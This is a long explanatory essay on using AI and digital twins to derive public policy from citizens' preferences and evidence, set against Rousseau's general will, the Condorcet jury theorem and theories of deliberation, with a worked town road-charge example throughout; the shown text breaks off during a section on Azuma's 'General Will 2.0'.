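# Deriving policy from citizens' preferences and evidence with AI, and the problem of the general will

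## How preferences and evidence could be turned into policy

An AI system for deriving policy would combine data on what citizens want with data on how the world works, then recommend government action or carry it out. Researchers already apply AI to many parts of this process. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a handbook with a chapter on the use of AI throughout a collective decision, from asking people what they want to designing the voting rule.

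Some terms have narrow meanings in this field. A *policy* is a course of action a government can adopt, such as a charge on cars entering a town centre. An *outcome* is a result of a policy, such as faster buses or emptier shops. A *preference* is a person's ranking of options. People may state their preferences or show them in behaviour, and others may try to predict them. An *aggregation rule* is a procedure, such as majority voting, that turns many people's preferences into one collective ranking or choice. A *language model* is an AI system, trained on text, that can read, write and predict answers.

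People's preferences about policies usually depend on what they expect the policies to do. A resident who supports a road charge because they expect it to clean the air would stop supporting it if they learned that it would not. A town therefore cannot decide what it should do from a survey of what people want unless it also has some evidence about the effects of each option.

### The steps in one town

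Suppose a town council is deciding whether to charge drivers for entering the centre. It has three options: no charge, £3 a day or £8 a day. The town has 40,000 adults, and 2,000 of them answer the council's survey.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Collect preferences | Survey answers, written comments, perhaps parking records | Rankings of the three options by 2,000 residents |
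| Fill in missing ones | Those rankings, plus the age, district and travel habits of the other adults | A predicted ranking for each of the 40,000 |
| Correct for mistaken beliefs | The rankings, what residents believe about the charge, and the facts | An estimate of how each would rank the options if informed |
| Combine | The corrected rankings and an aggregation rule | One ranking for the town |
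| Predict outcomes | Traffic counts, bus timetables, incomes | Expected traffic, air quality and revenue under each option |
| Choose | The town's ranking and the forecasts | One option, with its details |
| Put into effect | The chosen option | A by-law, cameras and bills |

A system can ask people for their preferences or infer them. César Hidalgo, who proposed a design of this kind in 2018, distinguishes active from passive data in *Augmented Democracy*. Active data include questionnaires and people's corrections of wrong predictions. People produce passive data, such as reading habits and purchases, for other purposes. These data are plentiful but hard to interpret. Parking records can show that a resident drives into the centre every weekday, but not whether she would welcome a £3 daily charge in return for emptier roads.

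Filling in the gaps requires prediction, often by a *digital twin*, a model of one citizen that predicts or expresses that citizen's preferences. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, distinguishes gaps in who answered from gaps in which options they were asked about. The 38,000 adults who never answered are a gap of the first kind. A gap of the second kind arises if a councillor suggests £5 after the survey closes, because even the 2,000 who answered have not ranked it and the system has to estimate how they would have.

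Some of the rankings will rest on mistakes. A driver may oppose the charge because she believes the money will go to general spending, when the council has committed it to buses. The third step tries to estimate her *informed preference*, which is what she would prefer if she knew the relevant facts. Another driver may know all the facts and still not want to pay, which is not a mistake. In practice, whoever designs the step will have to tell the two drivers apart.

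The rule used to combine rankings can change which policy wins, even when the rankings stay the same. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, give a standard example with seven voters and three candidates, which is adapted here to seven residents and the town's three options. Four residents rank no charge first, then £3, then £8. Two rank £3 first, then £8, then no charge. One ranks £8 first, then £3, then no charge. If the option with the most first places wins, the town has no charge, by four first places to two and one. The Borda count, another common rule, gives an option two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for each last place. No charge then scores 4 × 2 = 8, the £3 charge scores 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 9, and the £8 charge scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4, so the town charges £3.

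The council needs a traffic model to make the forecasts, and transport planners have used such models for over half a century. In *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making*, Yan, Dai and Nie (2025) use a model in which residents with different incomes choose between bus and car based on cost and convenience. More cars slow traffic for everyone. Fares, a sales tax, a fee on drivers and a subsidy pay for the buses, so a higher driver fee both discourages driving and funds better bus service, which leads more people to switch from driving. The model accounts for this feedback when it calculates travel times, costs and bus use for each policy.

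Forecasts of this type have a poor record. Yan and colleagues cite research by Bent Flyvbjerg and others, who found that demand forecasts missed by more than 20% for about 85% of rail projects and half of road projects. A charge on existing streets is a smaller change than a new railway, so the town's forecasts may be more accurate, but the council would be unwise to base its decision on a small difference between two forecasts.

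Choosing a policy then requires a way to score the outcomes. A *utility function* is a formula that scores each outcome by how much a person or group values it. Yan and colleagues scored policies both by the total utility of all travellers and by the utility of the worst-off traveller, and a charge that does well on one score may do badly on the other. Pournaras and colleagues point out that there is no established science for deciding which goal a government should optimise.

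The order of the steps can vary. Residents may rank the charges after seeing the forecasts, or they may say how much they care about clean air, short journeys and low costs and let the system find the charge that best serves those goals. The second arrangement requires less work from residents but relies more on the forecast, because residents who distrust it can no longer discount it. In either case, the last step produces new data, since traffic counts from the first months test the forecast and people who have lived with the charge may rank it differently.

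Yan and colleagues ran much of this sequence for Chicago and Houston without any residents. They set three levels each for the transit fare, the sales tax and the driver fee, giving 27 possible policies, and used the travel model to predict the results of each. Language models (GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, both from 2024) then stood in for the cities' communities and voted, either by approving policies or by ranking up to five. The winners broadly resembled the policies that the travel model scored highest, though the simulated residents were more averse to taxes. In Houston the GPT-4o agents favoured lower taxes and higher driver fees than in Chicago. The experiment shows that the steps can be run together in software. It is weak evidence about what Chicagoans want, because the agents had the travel model's output when they voted, and their votes were compared with that same model's results and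 not with a real referendum.

### Informing, proposing, deciding

Officials can delegate different amounts of power to the same system. At the lowest degree of delegation, the system *informs* officials. The council receives an estimate of how many adults would accept a £3 charge if the money went to buses, along with the traffic forecast, and councillors debate and vote as before. At the middle degree, the system *proposes* a policy, such as a £3 charge on weekdays with an exemption for disabled drivers, and the council can adopt, amend or reject the text. At the highest degree, it *decides*, and the charge takes effect with no further vote. Treating the output as the decision itself is *binding use*. In practice, the boundaries between these degrees are blurred. A council that has accepted forty proposals in a row without a change is close to binding use, even if its rules still require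 a vote.

How much citizens delegate to AI is separate from how much the government does. In a 2018 talk, transcribed in Amara's *A bold idea to replace politicians*, Hidalgo describes digital twins that a person can leave on autopilot or set to ask before every vote. The town could run 40,000 twins on autopilot and treat the tally as advice, or it could have every resident check every vote and treat the tally as law.

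Hidalgo recommends only unofficial, non-binding experiments for now, and describes a "dial" that runs from handing over one decision in a million to handing over most of them. Revel and Pénigaud welcome AI summaries of opinion to guide public debate but reject binding use, partly because citizens can follow a count of ballots but not how a language model weighed their words. This objection concerns *legitimacy*, the right of a decision-maker to decide for others, so it would apply even if the £3 charge were the best policy available.

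### From opinion polls to language models

People hoped to measure the public's will before computers existed. In 1888 the writer James Bryce looked forward to a day when the will of the majority could be ascertained at all times, and the pollster George Gallup often quoted him, as Igo (2006) recounts in *A Gold Mine and a Tool for Democracy*. Gallup published his first official poll in October 1935. A year later he correctly predicted Franklin Roosevelt's re-election, using far fewer respondents than the magazine *Literary Digest*, which had predicted that Roosevelt would lose.

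Isaac Asimov's 1955 story "Franchise" describes an extreme version of this idea. A computer called Multivac takes in most of what there is to know about economic and political conditions, then questions a single citizen to learn what it cannot measure. Marginal Revolution's *My Politico piece on Isaac Asimov and the ideologies of the future* (2013) gives "What do you think of the price of eggs?" as a sample question. The citizen's answers decide the election without anyone voting. Multivac combines data on conditions with data on what people want, much as the town's system would, but it surveys only one person.

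According to an account on Bunk, an American history site, five years after the story the company Simulmatics sorted American voters into 480 types and political issues into 52 clusters, and built a simulation to predict how each type would respond to a candidate's moves. In 2018, Hidalgo proposed *augmented democracy*, which would give each citizen a personal software agent instead of grouping citizens into types. He thought the technology was not ready. Language models have since removed one obstacle, because they work directly with the ordinary language people use to write both bills and complaints.

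### What a ballot leaves out

People who want such a system usually begin by pointing out how little information a ballot conveys. Schneier, in *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks* (2023), compares it to a restaurant menu, which limits diners with varied tastes to a short list of the many dishes a kitchen could cook. A voter with views on hundreds of issues likewise picks one of two, or perhaps five, candidates or parties. Schneier, who developed the idea with the AI researcher Tantum Collins, imagines a device that uses its owner's views to vote on issues large and small. He also warns against simply letting AI systems work out what to do.

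Party programmes add a second difficulty, because they tie proposals together. A resident who wants the road charge but dislikes the same party's plan for schools cannot vote for one without the other. In George Gallup's first poll, 60% of Americans thought the government was spending too much on relief and recovery, and 9% too little (Gallup, 2010). Yet Roosevelt, who was responsible for that spending, won easily the year after the poll against an opponent who campaigned against it. Opinion may have shifted in between, and early sampling was rough, but the two results are compatible because voters in an election choose between whole programmes.

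Gudiño-Rosero used a more recent online experiment, run during Brazil's 2022 presidential election, to test the rule that left-wing volunteers always prefer proposals from the programme of Lula, the left-wing candidate, to proposals from outside it. The rule was correct about 71% of the time, and language models trained on volunteers' choices did better. The 267 participants do not represent Brazil, but they crossed party lines often enough to make the programme a poor guide to their preferences.

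If people voted on everything, they could choose policies separately instead of in bundles, but they don't have enough time. In Amara's transcript, Hidalgo notes that the House of Representatives considered more than 6,000 bills in one two-year Congress, and the Senate more than 3,000. When Madrid invited residents to decide how to spend about 30 million euros, few proposals drew more than a few dozen votes. Hidalgo concludes that people lack "cognitive bandwidth" more than they lack channels of communication.

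The town could decide the road charge without AI by holding a referendum in which residents rank the three options. It could not hold referendums on several thousand questions a year, and the argument for prediction is strongest where there are many questions and most people will never look at them.

### Whether there is one will to find

A system of this kind is easiest to defend if the town already has a will about the charge for the system to discover. The philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau used the term *general will* for what a people wills as a body, aimed at the common good. If a general will exists, the system measures it. The result can be right or wrong, and better data should bring it closer to the truth. Otherwise, the wording of the survey, the correction of beliefs and the aggregation rule all help to produce the answer that the system appears to find. The example of the seven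 residents makes the measurement view harder to defend, because their rankings are complete and two respectable rules still pick different winners.

Revel and Pénigaud conclude that the collective will is indeterminate, and that polls, votes and AI summaries can represent it more or less reasonably but are not identical to it. The history of polling gives this view some support. Igo found that mid-twentieth-century polls projected a more unitary and harmonious public than could have existed, partly because of the pollsters' corporate clients and partly because of their assumptions about women, workers, immigrants and African Americans. These distortions do not prove that there was no collective will to measure, however. A defender of the general will can also object that the seven rankings may record only what each resident wants personally, and that Rousseau distinguished the sum of such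 private wants from what the town wills in common.

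## What Rousseau's general will is and whether it can be computed

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau looks for a form of association in which each member unites with all the others and still obeys only himself. His solution, in Book I, is a contract by which all members place themselves under the direction of the general will. Each citizen also keeps a private will, which may conflict with the general will. For example, a driver may want free entry to the town centre for himself but, as a citizen, want a town where the buses run on time. The community may compel him to follow the general will, which Rousseau notoriously describes as forcing him "to be free".

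### What the text says about wills, votes and laws

A defender of the town's system would rely on the distinction Rousseau draws in Book II, chapter 3 between the *will of all*, which is the sum of what individuals want for themselves, and the general will, which concerns only the common interest. Rousseau then suggests that the general will can be derived from the will of all. Private wills conflict and partly cancel out, and the general will is what remains, which he calls "the sum of the differences".

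Nobody is quite sure what this means. *Rousseau's General Will* (Grofman and Feld, 1988) started much of the modern argument by using a theorem about juries to interpret *The Social Contract*. *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest* (Estlund, Waldron and colleagues, 1989) contains criticisms by the philosophers David Estlund and Jeremy Waldron, with a reply by Grofman and Feld. Estlund suggests in a note that voters tend to err slightly towards their own interests, and that these small errors offset one another in a large population.

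For example, suppose a £3 charge serves the common interest, and five residents each name the charge they think best. Private interest shifts some answers below £3 and others above it, so the residents answer £0, £2, £3, £4 and £6. These shifts cancel out, and the average is £3. If the first three residents form a party and all answer £0, the average falls to £2, because one large shift has replaced their three different ones. Rousseau makes a similar complaint about factions in the same chapter.

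The average comes out right because the example started with £3 as the correct figure. A machine would have only the five answers. Each answer combines two unknowns, the resident's judgement of the common good and the effect of private interest, and collecting more answers of the same kind will not separate them. Relying on the average therefore means assuming that the effects of private interest cancel out. If all five residents would gain by leaving road repairs to their children, every answer will be too low, and so will the average.

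Rousseau adds that the result would always be good if citizens had adequate information and no communication with one another. The Japanese critic Hiroki Azuma takes this condition almost literally and looks for the general will in data that people leave behind without discussing anything. But Estlund points out that Rousseau says silence between citizens would be enough for a good result, not that it is necessary. Waldron adds that the chapter's next sentence contrasts this silence with intrigue and faction, not with open discussion.

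Book IV, chapter 2 matters more for the design of a system. Rousseau writes that when an assembly votes on a law, it asks citizens whether the proposal conforms to the general will, not exactly whether they approve of it. Each vote is an opinion on that question, and the count gives the answer. A citizen who loses the vote learns that he was mistaken about the general will. Because the general will is also his own, he remains free when he obeys the law. Rousseau says this holds only while the majority still has the qualities of the general will, a condition that critics sometimes leave out. In his account, a man who sells his vote answers a different question from the one the assembly asked him.

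By this standard, the town asked the wrong question when it had 2,000 residents rank three charges by preference. A resident may rank "no charge" first because she drives to work every day, yet judge that £3 would be best for the town. Her ranking does not reveal that judgement, so a system that extends her ranking to similar residents will miss their judgements too.

Rousseau also limits what the general will can be about. In Book II, chapter 6, a law must come from the whole people and apply to the whole people. It can create classes of citizens and even privileges, but it cannot name the people to whom they apply. A £3 charge with an exemption for disabled drivers meets this condition, but a charge that exempts one named haulage firm does not. A system that calculates a separate charge for each resident from her parking records probably fails it too. Decisions about particular people and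 cases belong to the government, which applies the laws. Much of a council's ordinary business, such as choosing a builder or moving a bus stop, is of this kind, so on Rousseau's terms there is no general will about it to compute. Grofman and Feld concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice, since American tax rules that look general may apply to only one corporation.

In Book II, chapter 7, on the lawgiver, Rousseau writes that finding the best rules for a nation would require a superior intelligence that understands human passions and feels none of them. This can at first seem to describe a machine. But the lawgiver has no right to enact laws. In the terms used for the town's system, he may propose but never decide, because no one can be sure that a particular will agrees with the general will until the people have voted on it freely. Rousseau also thinks that lawgivers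 have had to attribute their laws to the gods because ordinary people could not follow the reasoning. A council that asked residents to trust a model they could not follow would be in a similar position.

In Book III, chapter 15, Rousseau denies that anyone can will on another's behalf. He holds that deputies are only the people's stewards and that any law the people have not ratified in person is void. This would appear to rule out lawmaking by digital twins as well as by members of parliament.

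These passages are hard to combine, and Waldron thinks that everything in the book probably can't be fit into a single coherent theory. What a machine would have to compute therefore depends on which passages an interpreter treats as central.

### A common interest that exists before any vote

On the most literal interpretation, the residents share certain interests, whether or not anyone has noticed them, and the general will is the will to pursue those interests. W. G. Runciman and Amartya Sen made this idea precise in 1965 using the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does best by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but everyone does better if nobody acts selfishly than if everyone does.

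Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people commute into the centre every day. Driving saves each of them 10 minutes compared with the bus, but each car delays every other traveller, including those on buses, by 0.02 minutes. If all of them drive, each saves 10 minutes but loses about 20 to the other cars. Nobody has a reason to switch alone, because a driver who took the bus would give up the 10 minutes and still be delayed by the other 999 cars. Parking records would show that all 1,000 choose to drive, and that is the will of all. Yet they would all get to work sooner under a charge high enough to put everyone on the bus.

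A machine could find a common interest of this sort, and might do it better than an assembly. It would need data on how each option affects each resident, including effects that residents have not noticed, and an account of which effects count as interests. The right policy would serve an interest that all residents share. A majority could be wrong to vote against it, so opinion surveys would only give clues about which policy is right.

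Common interests may not be enough to settle a decision. Suppose that charges of £3 and £5 would both leave every resident better off than no charge, but drivers would gain more from the lower charge and bus passengers from the higher. Their common interest rules out having no charge but does not determine which of the two to set. In other cases, people may have no common interest at all. Estlund argues that the common interest must be some function of individual interests, so Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, usually understood as a result about voting, applies here too, and some sets of interests will yield no common one. He allows that a defender of the general will could reply that people with nothing in common are not a political community, but says this reply needs an account of which groups are communities. Without one, a defender could dismiss every failure to find a common good.

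The data don't supply the account of interests either. Somebody has to decide how many minutes of travel a year of cleaner air is worth, and whether future residents count. Grofman and Feld cite Edmund Burke's remark that society is a contract with the dead and the unborn, and think the public interest may extend beyond the interests of people now alive. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *Artificial intelligence, the common good, and the democratic deficit in AI governance*, notes broad agreement that AI should contribute to the common good but little clarity about what that means, and leaves part of the answer to further public deliberation. Designers who settle these questions in advance are making a political decision, even if their traffic model is accurate.

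### The majority's judgement of the common good

Grofman and Feld find three elements in Rousseau's theory: there is a common good, citizens sometimes misjudge it, and when they try to identify it and vote accordingly, the assembly's vote is the most reliable way to find it. Their reading centres on Book IV, chapter 2, and gives a machine something more definite to work with because it can be treated mathematically.

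The mathematics comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct. Each of *n* voters, where *n* is odd, picks the correct answer with probability *p*, and one voter's being right makes no difference to the chance that another is right. The probability that the majority is right is the sum, over every *k* greater than *n*/2, of

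C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways of choosing *k* voters out of *n*. With three voters who are each right 55% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.55³ = 0.166, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.55² × 0.45 = 0.408. The majority is right 57.5% of the time, a little more often than any one of them. With larger numbers the gain becomes enormous.

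| Number of voters | Majority right if each voter is right 55% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| 101 | about 84% | about 16% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

The last column shows why Waldron says the theorem "faces two ways". If voters do slightly worse than a coin toss, a large electorate is almost certain to be wrong. Voters who share a prejudice can do worse than chance. Condorcet worried about this because he thought a very large assembly could not consist of very enlightened people, and that its members would be right less than half the time on many questions. Waldron finds a similar pessimism in Rousseau, who asks how a "blind multitude" could carry out anything as difficult as legislation.

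To use the theorem, the town would need each resident's own judgement on one common question, such as whether a £3 charge would be better for the town than no charge. Rankings of what residents want for themselves would not work because, as Estlund points out, voters do not pool their wisdom when they answer different questions. He thinks this explains Rousseau's hostility to factions at least as well as the loss of independent votes does. The town would also need some reason to believe that its residents judge better than chance. The right answer would be whichever option is better for the town, and the vote count would be evidence of which option that is.

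That evidence is difficult to check. If residents predict whether a charge will reduce traffic by a tenth, the council can wait a year and find out how many were right. It has no such way to check their judgments about whether the charge is good for the town as a whole. The council can measure residents' competence at forecasting and hope that they are also competent at judging the town's good.

If a machine could measure each person's competence, a further difficulty would arise, because equal votes are not generally the most accurate way to combine judgements of unequal quality. The most accurate weight for a voter who is right with probability *p* is proportional to the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Grofman and Feld give the example of a group of nine in which three people are right 90% of the time and six are right 60% of the time. With equal votes, the majority is right 91% of the time.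 With the best weights, 2.20 for each of the three and 0.41 for each of the six, the group is right 97% of the time. The same formula gives a negative weight to anyone who does worse than chance, so that person's vote for a proposal would count against it. A machine designed only for accuracy would use these weights, but Rousseau would reject them because he insists in a note to Book II, chapter 2 that every vote must count and that any exclusion is a breach of generality.

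Scholars also disagree about whether the theorem applies to Rousseau at all. *Rousseau's General Will and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, a 2011 article, argues that for Rousseau the majority's opinion constitutes the general will and is not merely strong evidence of it. If so, no independent standard makes voters right or wrong, and the theorem does not apply. Some of Book IV supports this reading, particularly the remark that the general will is found by counting votes. But Rousseau also writes that the people is "often deceived" and that the majority can lose the qualities of the general will. It is hard to see how a majority could fail in these ways if its opinion constituted the general will. This reading would also be a greater obstacle to computing the general will than the view that the majority's opinion is evidence of it. A machine could correctly forecast how the town would vote,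 but there would be no general will for the forecast to match until the town voted.

### When one model supplies the votes

Suppose the town accepts the jury theorem and, to get the benefit of large numbers, asks a language model to supply judgements for the 38,000 adults who did not answer the survey. Suppose also that the model is right about such questions 55% of the time and makes the same error for every resident, so the predicted votes are either all right or all wrong. The majority is then right 55% of the time, however many votes the model predicts, which is no better than asking the model once.

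In this situation the theorem is a reason not to predict at all. If the 2,000 residents who answered judged independently, and each was right 55% of the time, their majority would be right more than 99.99% of the time. Adding the 38,000 predictions lowers that figure to 55%, because the 2,000 residents cannot outvote them.

Errors can cause this damage even when only some voters share them. Suppose a share *s* of a very large electorate copies one source that is right 55% of the time, and everyone else judges independently with the same accuracy. When the source is wrong, the correct answer gets (1 − *s*) × 0.55 of the vote, which is less than half if *s* is above one eleventh, or about 9%. Above that share, the electorate is right only when the source is right.

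Grofman and Feld describe a human version of this, in which two people control a group of three, whose three votes control a group of five, which controls a group of nine, and so on. However large the whole group becomes, it judges no better than its average member. A model that votes on everyone's behalf produces the same result without any conspiracy.

Human voters share sources too, but Waldron argues that this does not matter much, because independence concerns how people use their competence in voting and not how they acquired it. People who read the same newspapers and argue in the same coffee houses can still vote independently, so long as nobody votes one way just because somebody else does. The model differs from a shared newspaper because readers can disbelieve a newspaper, while a resident whose vote comes from the model never has the chance to disbelieve it. Waldron also somewhat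 understates the effect of shared sources on human electorates, though the problem is milder there than with the model. Franz Dietrich and Christian List showed in 2004 that if all jurors rely on the same body of evidence, adding jurors cannot raise the majority's accuracy above the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

A better reply is that a good enough model would reproduce each resident's own judgement, including the mistakes. The mistakes would then differ from person to person, as they do in life, and the theorem would apply again. This is correct, but it requires data on how each resident judges public questions, and the town has only age, district and travel habits for the 38,000. A model that relies on these will give similar answers for people who share all three, so the number of independent judgements will be closer to the number of such groups than to the number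 of residents.

### The result of public reasoning

Jury models assume that voters have already formed their judgements when the count begins, but many democratic theorists think the important part happens before then. *The Reception of Social Choice Theory By Democratic Theory* (Mackie, 2006) describes how some theorists in the 1980s used the mathematics of voting to argue against democracy, and how democracy's defenders responded. One group answered that votes approximate an independent standard of justice, and another that deliberation could reduce the mathematical problems.

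The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas is the best-known defender of deliberation. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), he holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in rational discourse. Thirty years earlier, he had complained that Rousseau wanted democracy without public debate. Bernard Manin argued in a 1985 essay that a legitimate law results from the deliberation of all and need not express the will of all. On this approach, citizens form the general will, if the term is still useful, by giving one another reasons.

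Rousseau gives this approach mixed support. He treats long debates and tumult in the assembly as signs that private interests have taken over. But Estlund cites a 1764 note in which Rousseau distinguishes between deliberating, stating a view with reasons, and voting, and places the first two before the vote. Rousseau also requires the people to assemble in one place, which would be odd if they were only going to fill in ballots.

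A machine working along these lines would need arguments as well as positions. It would need a record of which objections to the charge went unanswered, who changed their minds and why, and who had no chance to speak. The right answer would be one that the residents could accept after a discussion in which nobody could bully or deceive anyone. Since real discussions are never quite like this, Habermas's principle is about what people *could* agree to. That seems to leave room for simulation, and the town might not need to hold a debate if a model can work out what residents would conclude after an ideal one.

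Habermas rejects this. He argues that no one can carry out the test alone on behalf of others, because people work out their interests partly by having to defend them, so those concerned must actually talk to each other. Discussion can also change the options. Shopkeepers who fear losing trade might meet bus passengers who care only about the morning rush, and together they might propose free entry after four o'clock, which was not on the survey. A good model might well produce the same proposal, but it would be a contribution to the discussion, like one from a clever resident, and the residents would still have to adopt it.

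A simulated debate can at least be tested. The council could ask a hundred randomly chosen residents to discuss the charge for a weekend, then compare their conclusion with the model's forecast. It should probably do this with several groups, because they may disagree. If five groups reached three different conclusions, public reasoning in the town would have no single result for the model to predict. The case for insisting on deliberation is also less settled than its supporters suggest. Grofman and Feld found only limited evidence that discussion improves a group's accuracy beyond the statistical gain from combining many people's judgments.

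### No determinate will at all

The most sceptical interpretation starts from the possibility that there is no single result. The French theorists Claude Lefort and Pierre Rosanvallon reject the idea that the people has an existing will that can be measured. Lefort argued that the place of power in a democracy is empty, meaning that politicians occupy it for a time but nobody embodies the people. He also argued that an election, when the people is supposed to express itself, breaks society up into separate individuals to be counted. Rosanvallon describes the people as impossible to find in any one form. He argues that elections depend on the fiction that the majority stands for everyone, and he thinks that independent authorities, constitutional courts and close attention to particular cases each represent the whole in some other, partial way.

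Revel and Pénigaud's conclusion that the collective will is indeterminate fits this view. Counting the seven residents' first choices resulted in no charge, while the Borda count resulted in a £3 charge. If their rankings contained one collective will, one of these methods would have to be wrong, and the rankings do not show which. The result also depends on which options the survey offers, when it is held and where the town's boundary lies. Commuters from the next village will also pay the charge, but a survey of the town cannot establish whether they belong to the people whose will is in question.

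Defenders of the jury theorem can answer part of this. If voters are judging the common good rather than expressing preferences, one voting rule may be more likely than another to pick the best option. Grofman and Feld argue that larger differences in value should tend to produce larger majorities, and that where votes show this pattern and voters do better than chance on average, the Borda winner can serve as an indicator of the general will. This would favour the £3 charge if the seven residents had judged which charge best served the common good, but they ranked the charges by what they wanted.

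Supporters of indeterminacy do not always state its limits. Both rules put the £8 charge last. In direct comparisons, residents prefer having no charge to an £8 charge by four votes to three, and prefer a £3 charge to an £8 one by six to one. A system that announced an £8 charge as their will would be wrong on any reasonable view. And if all seven had put £3 first, it would be perverse to deny that they had a collective will about the charge. The sceptical thesis is therefore most convincing as a claim about contested questions. For those, a machine would need the rankings and a range of defensible rules, survey wordings and boundaries. It should output every option that wins under at least one defensible combination of these. It could be wrong by leaving out a defensible option or including one that nobody could defend, but no single option would be the right answer.

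Minor questions pose a different difficulty because most residents will have no view on many of them. If a model supplies a view for these residents, it has not discovered one they already held.

Some of the sceptics' concern is political. Jacob Talmon, in 1952, and Isaiah Berlin blamed Rousseau for a doctrine that allowed rulers to treat opponents as people who did not know their own will. Rousseau's biographer Maurice Cranston thought Talmon's charge unsustainable, and Rousseau does require citizens themselves to vote. The charge becomes much harder to answer if a system drops the vote but keeps the idea that citizens can be mistaken about their own will. An official with a trusted machine could then tell opponents that they had misread their own will without ever having asked them.

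### Kim and Tallent on AI

Two recent papers apply the general will directly to AI and reach nearly opposite conclusions. Kim (2024), in *Political AI and the General Will of Rousseau*, presents AI as a way to form the general will where democratic institutions have failed. Kim argues that majority voting leaves out minorities, that legislators serve their parties, and that it is practically impossible for real citizens to form a general will. In Kim's view, an AI system can act as a neutral third party, gather opinions on a large scale and find the best policy for everyone. Kim writes that if large collections of data replace the will of the people in lawmaking, an AI that works from those data can be regarded as a legitimate political power.

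The argument has a serious problem at its centre, because Kim also insists that the general will is a moral standard for judging laws, comparable to Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, and not an empirical fact that anyone could find by counting. Data on what citizens say and do are empirical facts, so more of them will give a more exact picture of the will of all, which Kim rightly separates from the general will. One of Kim's examples, a system named ROBAMA that is said to survey more than 5,000 opinions a day, would collect exactly the kind of data that Kim has ruled out as a way to find the general will.

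If the general will is a standard, Kim could argue that a machine might apply it to proposed laws instead of looking for it in opinions. Kim does describe AI as a rule-based system of ethical reasoning, but that description does not fit the language models in the paper, which learn patterns from very large amounts of text. Kim elsewhere describes neural networks as drawing inferences from similarity, and a system that reasons by similarity to past laws and rulings will tend to repeat whatever was wrong with them. A system without personal ambition can also still be biased, and Kim lists verbal, gender and political biases among ChatGPT's limitations.

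The paper is also unfair to Rousseau's view of majority voting. According to Kim, Rousseau's theory implies that a majority vote is neither a rational nor a just way to decide. But in Book IV, chapter 2, Rousseau writes that after the original contract the vote of the majority always binds the rest. He sets conditions for this, which a faction that outvotes everyone else does not meet, but he does not propose replacing the vote.

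Kim is more cautious in the later pages, warning that governments and companies could monopolise the data, calling for AI that can explain its conclusions, and rejecting the idea of leaving most people's lives to a machine that only experts understand. Kim also agrees with Rousseau that citizens are free only if they take part in forming the general will, which rules out letting data form it for them. The part of Kim's proposal that is consistent with this view is an AI lawgiver in Rousseau's sense, which drafts laws but has no right to pass them.

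In *Rousseau's "General Will" and AI*, Tallent (2025) starts from the companies that own AI systems and argues that AI erodes the general will by privatising public debate, individualising people's practices, weakening both personal and collective will, and creating a risk of technological despotism. As remedies, Tallent proposes education and wider public discussion of AI, platforms for public participation, and a renewed social contract in which citizens take part in choices about AI.

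The complaint about private control of debate has a firm basis in Rousseau. A few firms that decide what millions of people discuss could act as the large partial associations he feared, even if they never tell anyone how to vote. As for the complaint about individualisation, Rousseau wanted each citizen to think only his own thoughts, so separating citizens is not harmful in itself on his account. It becomes harmful if residents who each see different news no longer have a common question to answer. It also becomes harmful if one company's system shapes all their news, because residents may then look independent and still make the same mistakes.

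The charge that AI erodes the collective will also seems to presuppose that such a will existed. On Lefort's and Rosanvallon's view, there was never a determinate collective will. Tallent could accept this and still object that AI damages the conditions in which citizens argue and reach decisions together. That charge is easier to defend, and researchers can investigate it by comparing places or periods in which people relied on these systems to different degrees.

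A participation platform that asks residents what they want will collect the will of all. To get closer to Rousseau's general will, the town would have to ask each resident at least which charge she would prefer for herself and which she thinks would be best for the town, and publish both counts.

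## Collecting preferences and predicting the missing ones

Even if the council's survey asked both questions, 38,000 of the 40,000 adults would not have answered it. The council could try to persuade more of them to reply, infer their preferences from records of what they do, or use a model to predict what they would have said.

### Answers to questions

A survey answer records what a person is willing to say about one question, in words that somebody else chose. She knows she is answering a public question, and can refuse or say that she has no opinion. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, reports in *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) that 19% of adults were not sure whether the United States or China gains more from trade between the two. Councillors who found as much uncertainty about the road charge might sensibly explain the scheme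 before voting on it.

A survey does not need many answers if the people who answer are representative of the population. If 2,000 randomly chosen residents replied and half of them supported a £3 charge, the margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 2,000), or about 2.2 percentage points. But people choose whether to fill in a council survey, and a driver who is angry about the charge is more likely to respond than someone who rarely visits the centre. Pollsters correct for this by giving extra weight to answers from groups that responded less often. This works only to the extent that the people who answered resemble the rest of their group.

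Surveys also miss any option that nobody thought to include, and they make opinions look steadier than they are. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a study of 2,058 Americans in which digital twins matched about 72% of people's answers. That was 88% of the rate at which participants matched their own answers when asked the same questions again, which implies that they repeated only about 82% of them. A system that knew all of a resident's earlier answers would therefore still get some of her later ones wrong.

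### Traces of behaviour and Azuma's "General Will 2.0"

Behavioural records, which Hidalgo calls passive data, cover many people who never answer surveys. These records show what people choose from the options they have, but not what they would choose if the options were different.

Hiroki Azuma made an ambitious case for using such records in *General Will 2.0: Rousseau, Freud, Google* (2011 in Japanese, 2014 in English). Teraoka (2017) explains in *Towards the New Democratic Accessibility* that Azuma starts from Rousseau's mathematical language. He compares the will of all to a sum of scalars, which are plain quantities, and the general will to a sum of vectors, which also have a direction, so that opposite desires cancel out. Azuma takes Rousseau's remark about silent citizens literally, so he thinks the general will can be found without debate, from a record of what people desire. Companies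 such as Google already keep such a record, and Azuma calls this database the "general will 2.0". He draws on Freud because people are unaware of many of their desires, and patterns across millions of searches and posts may show wishes that no individual has put into words.

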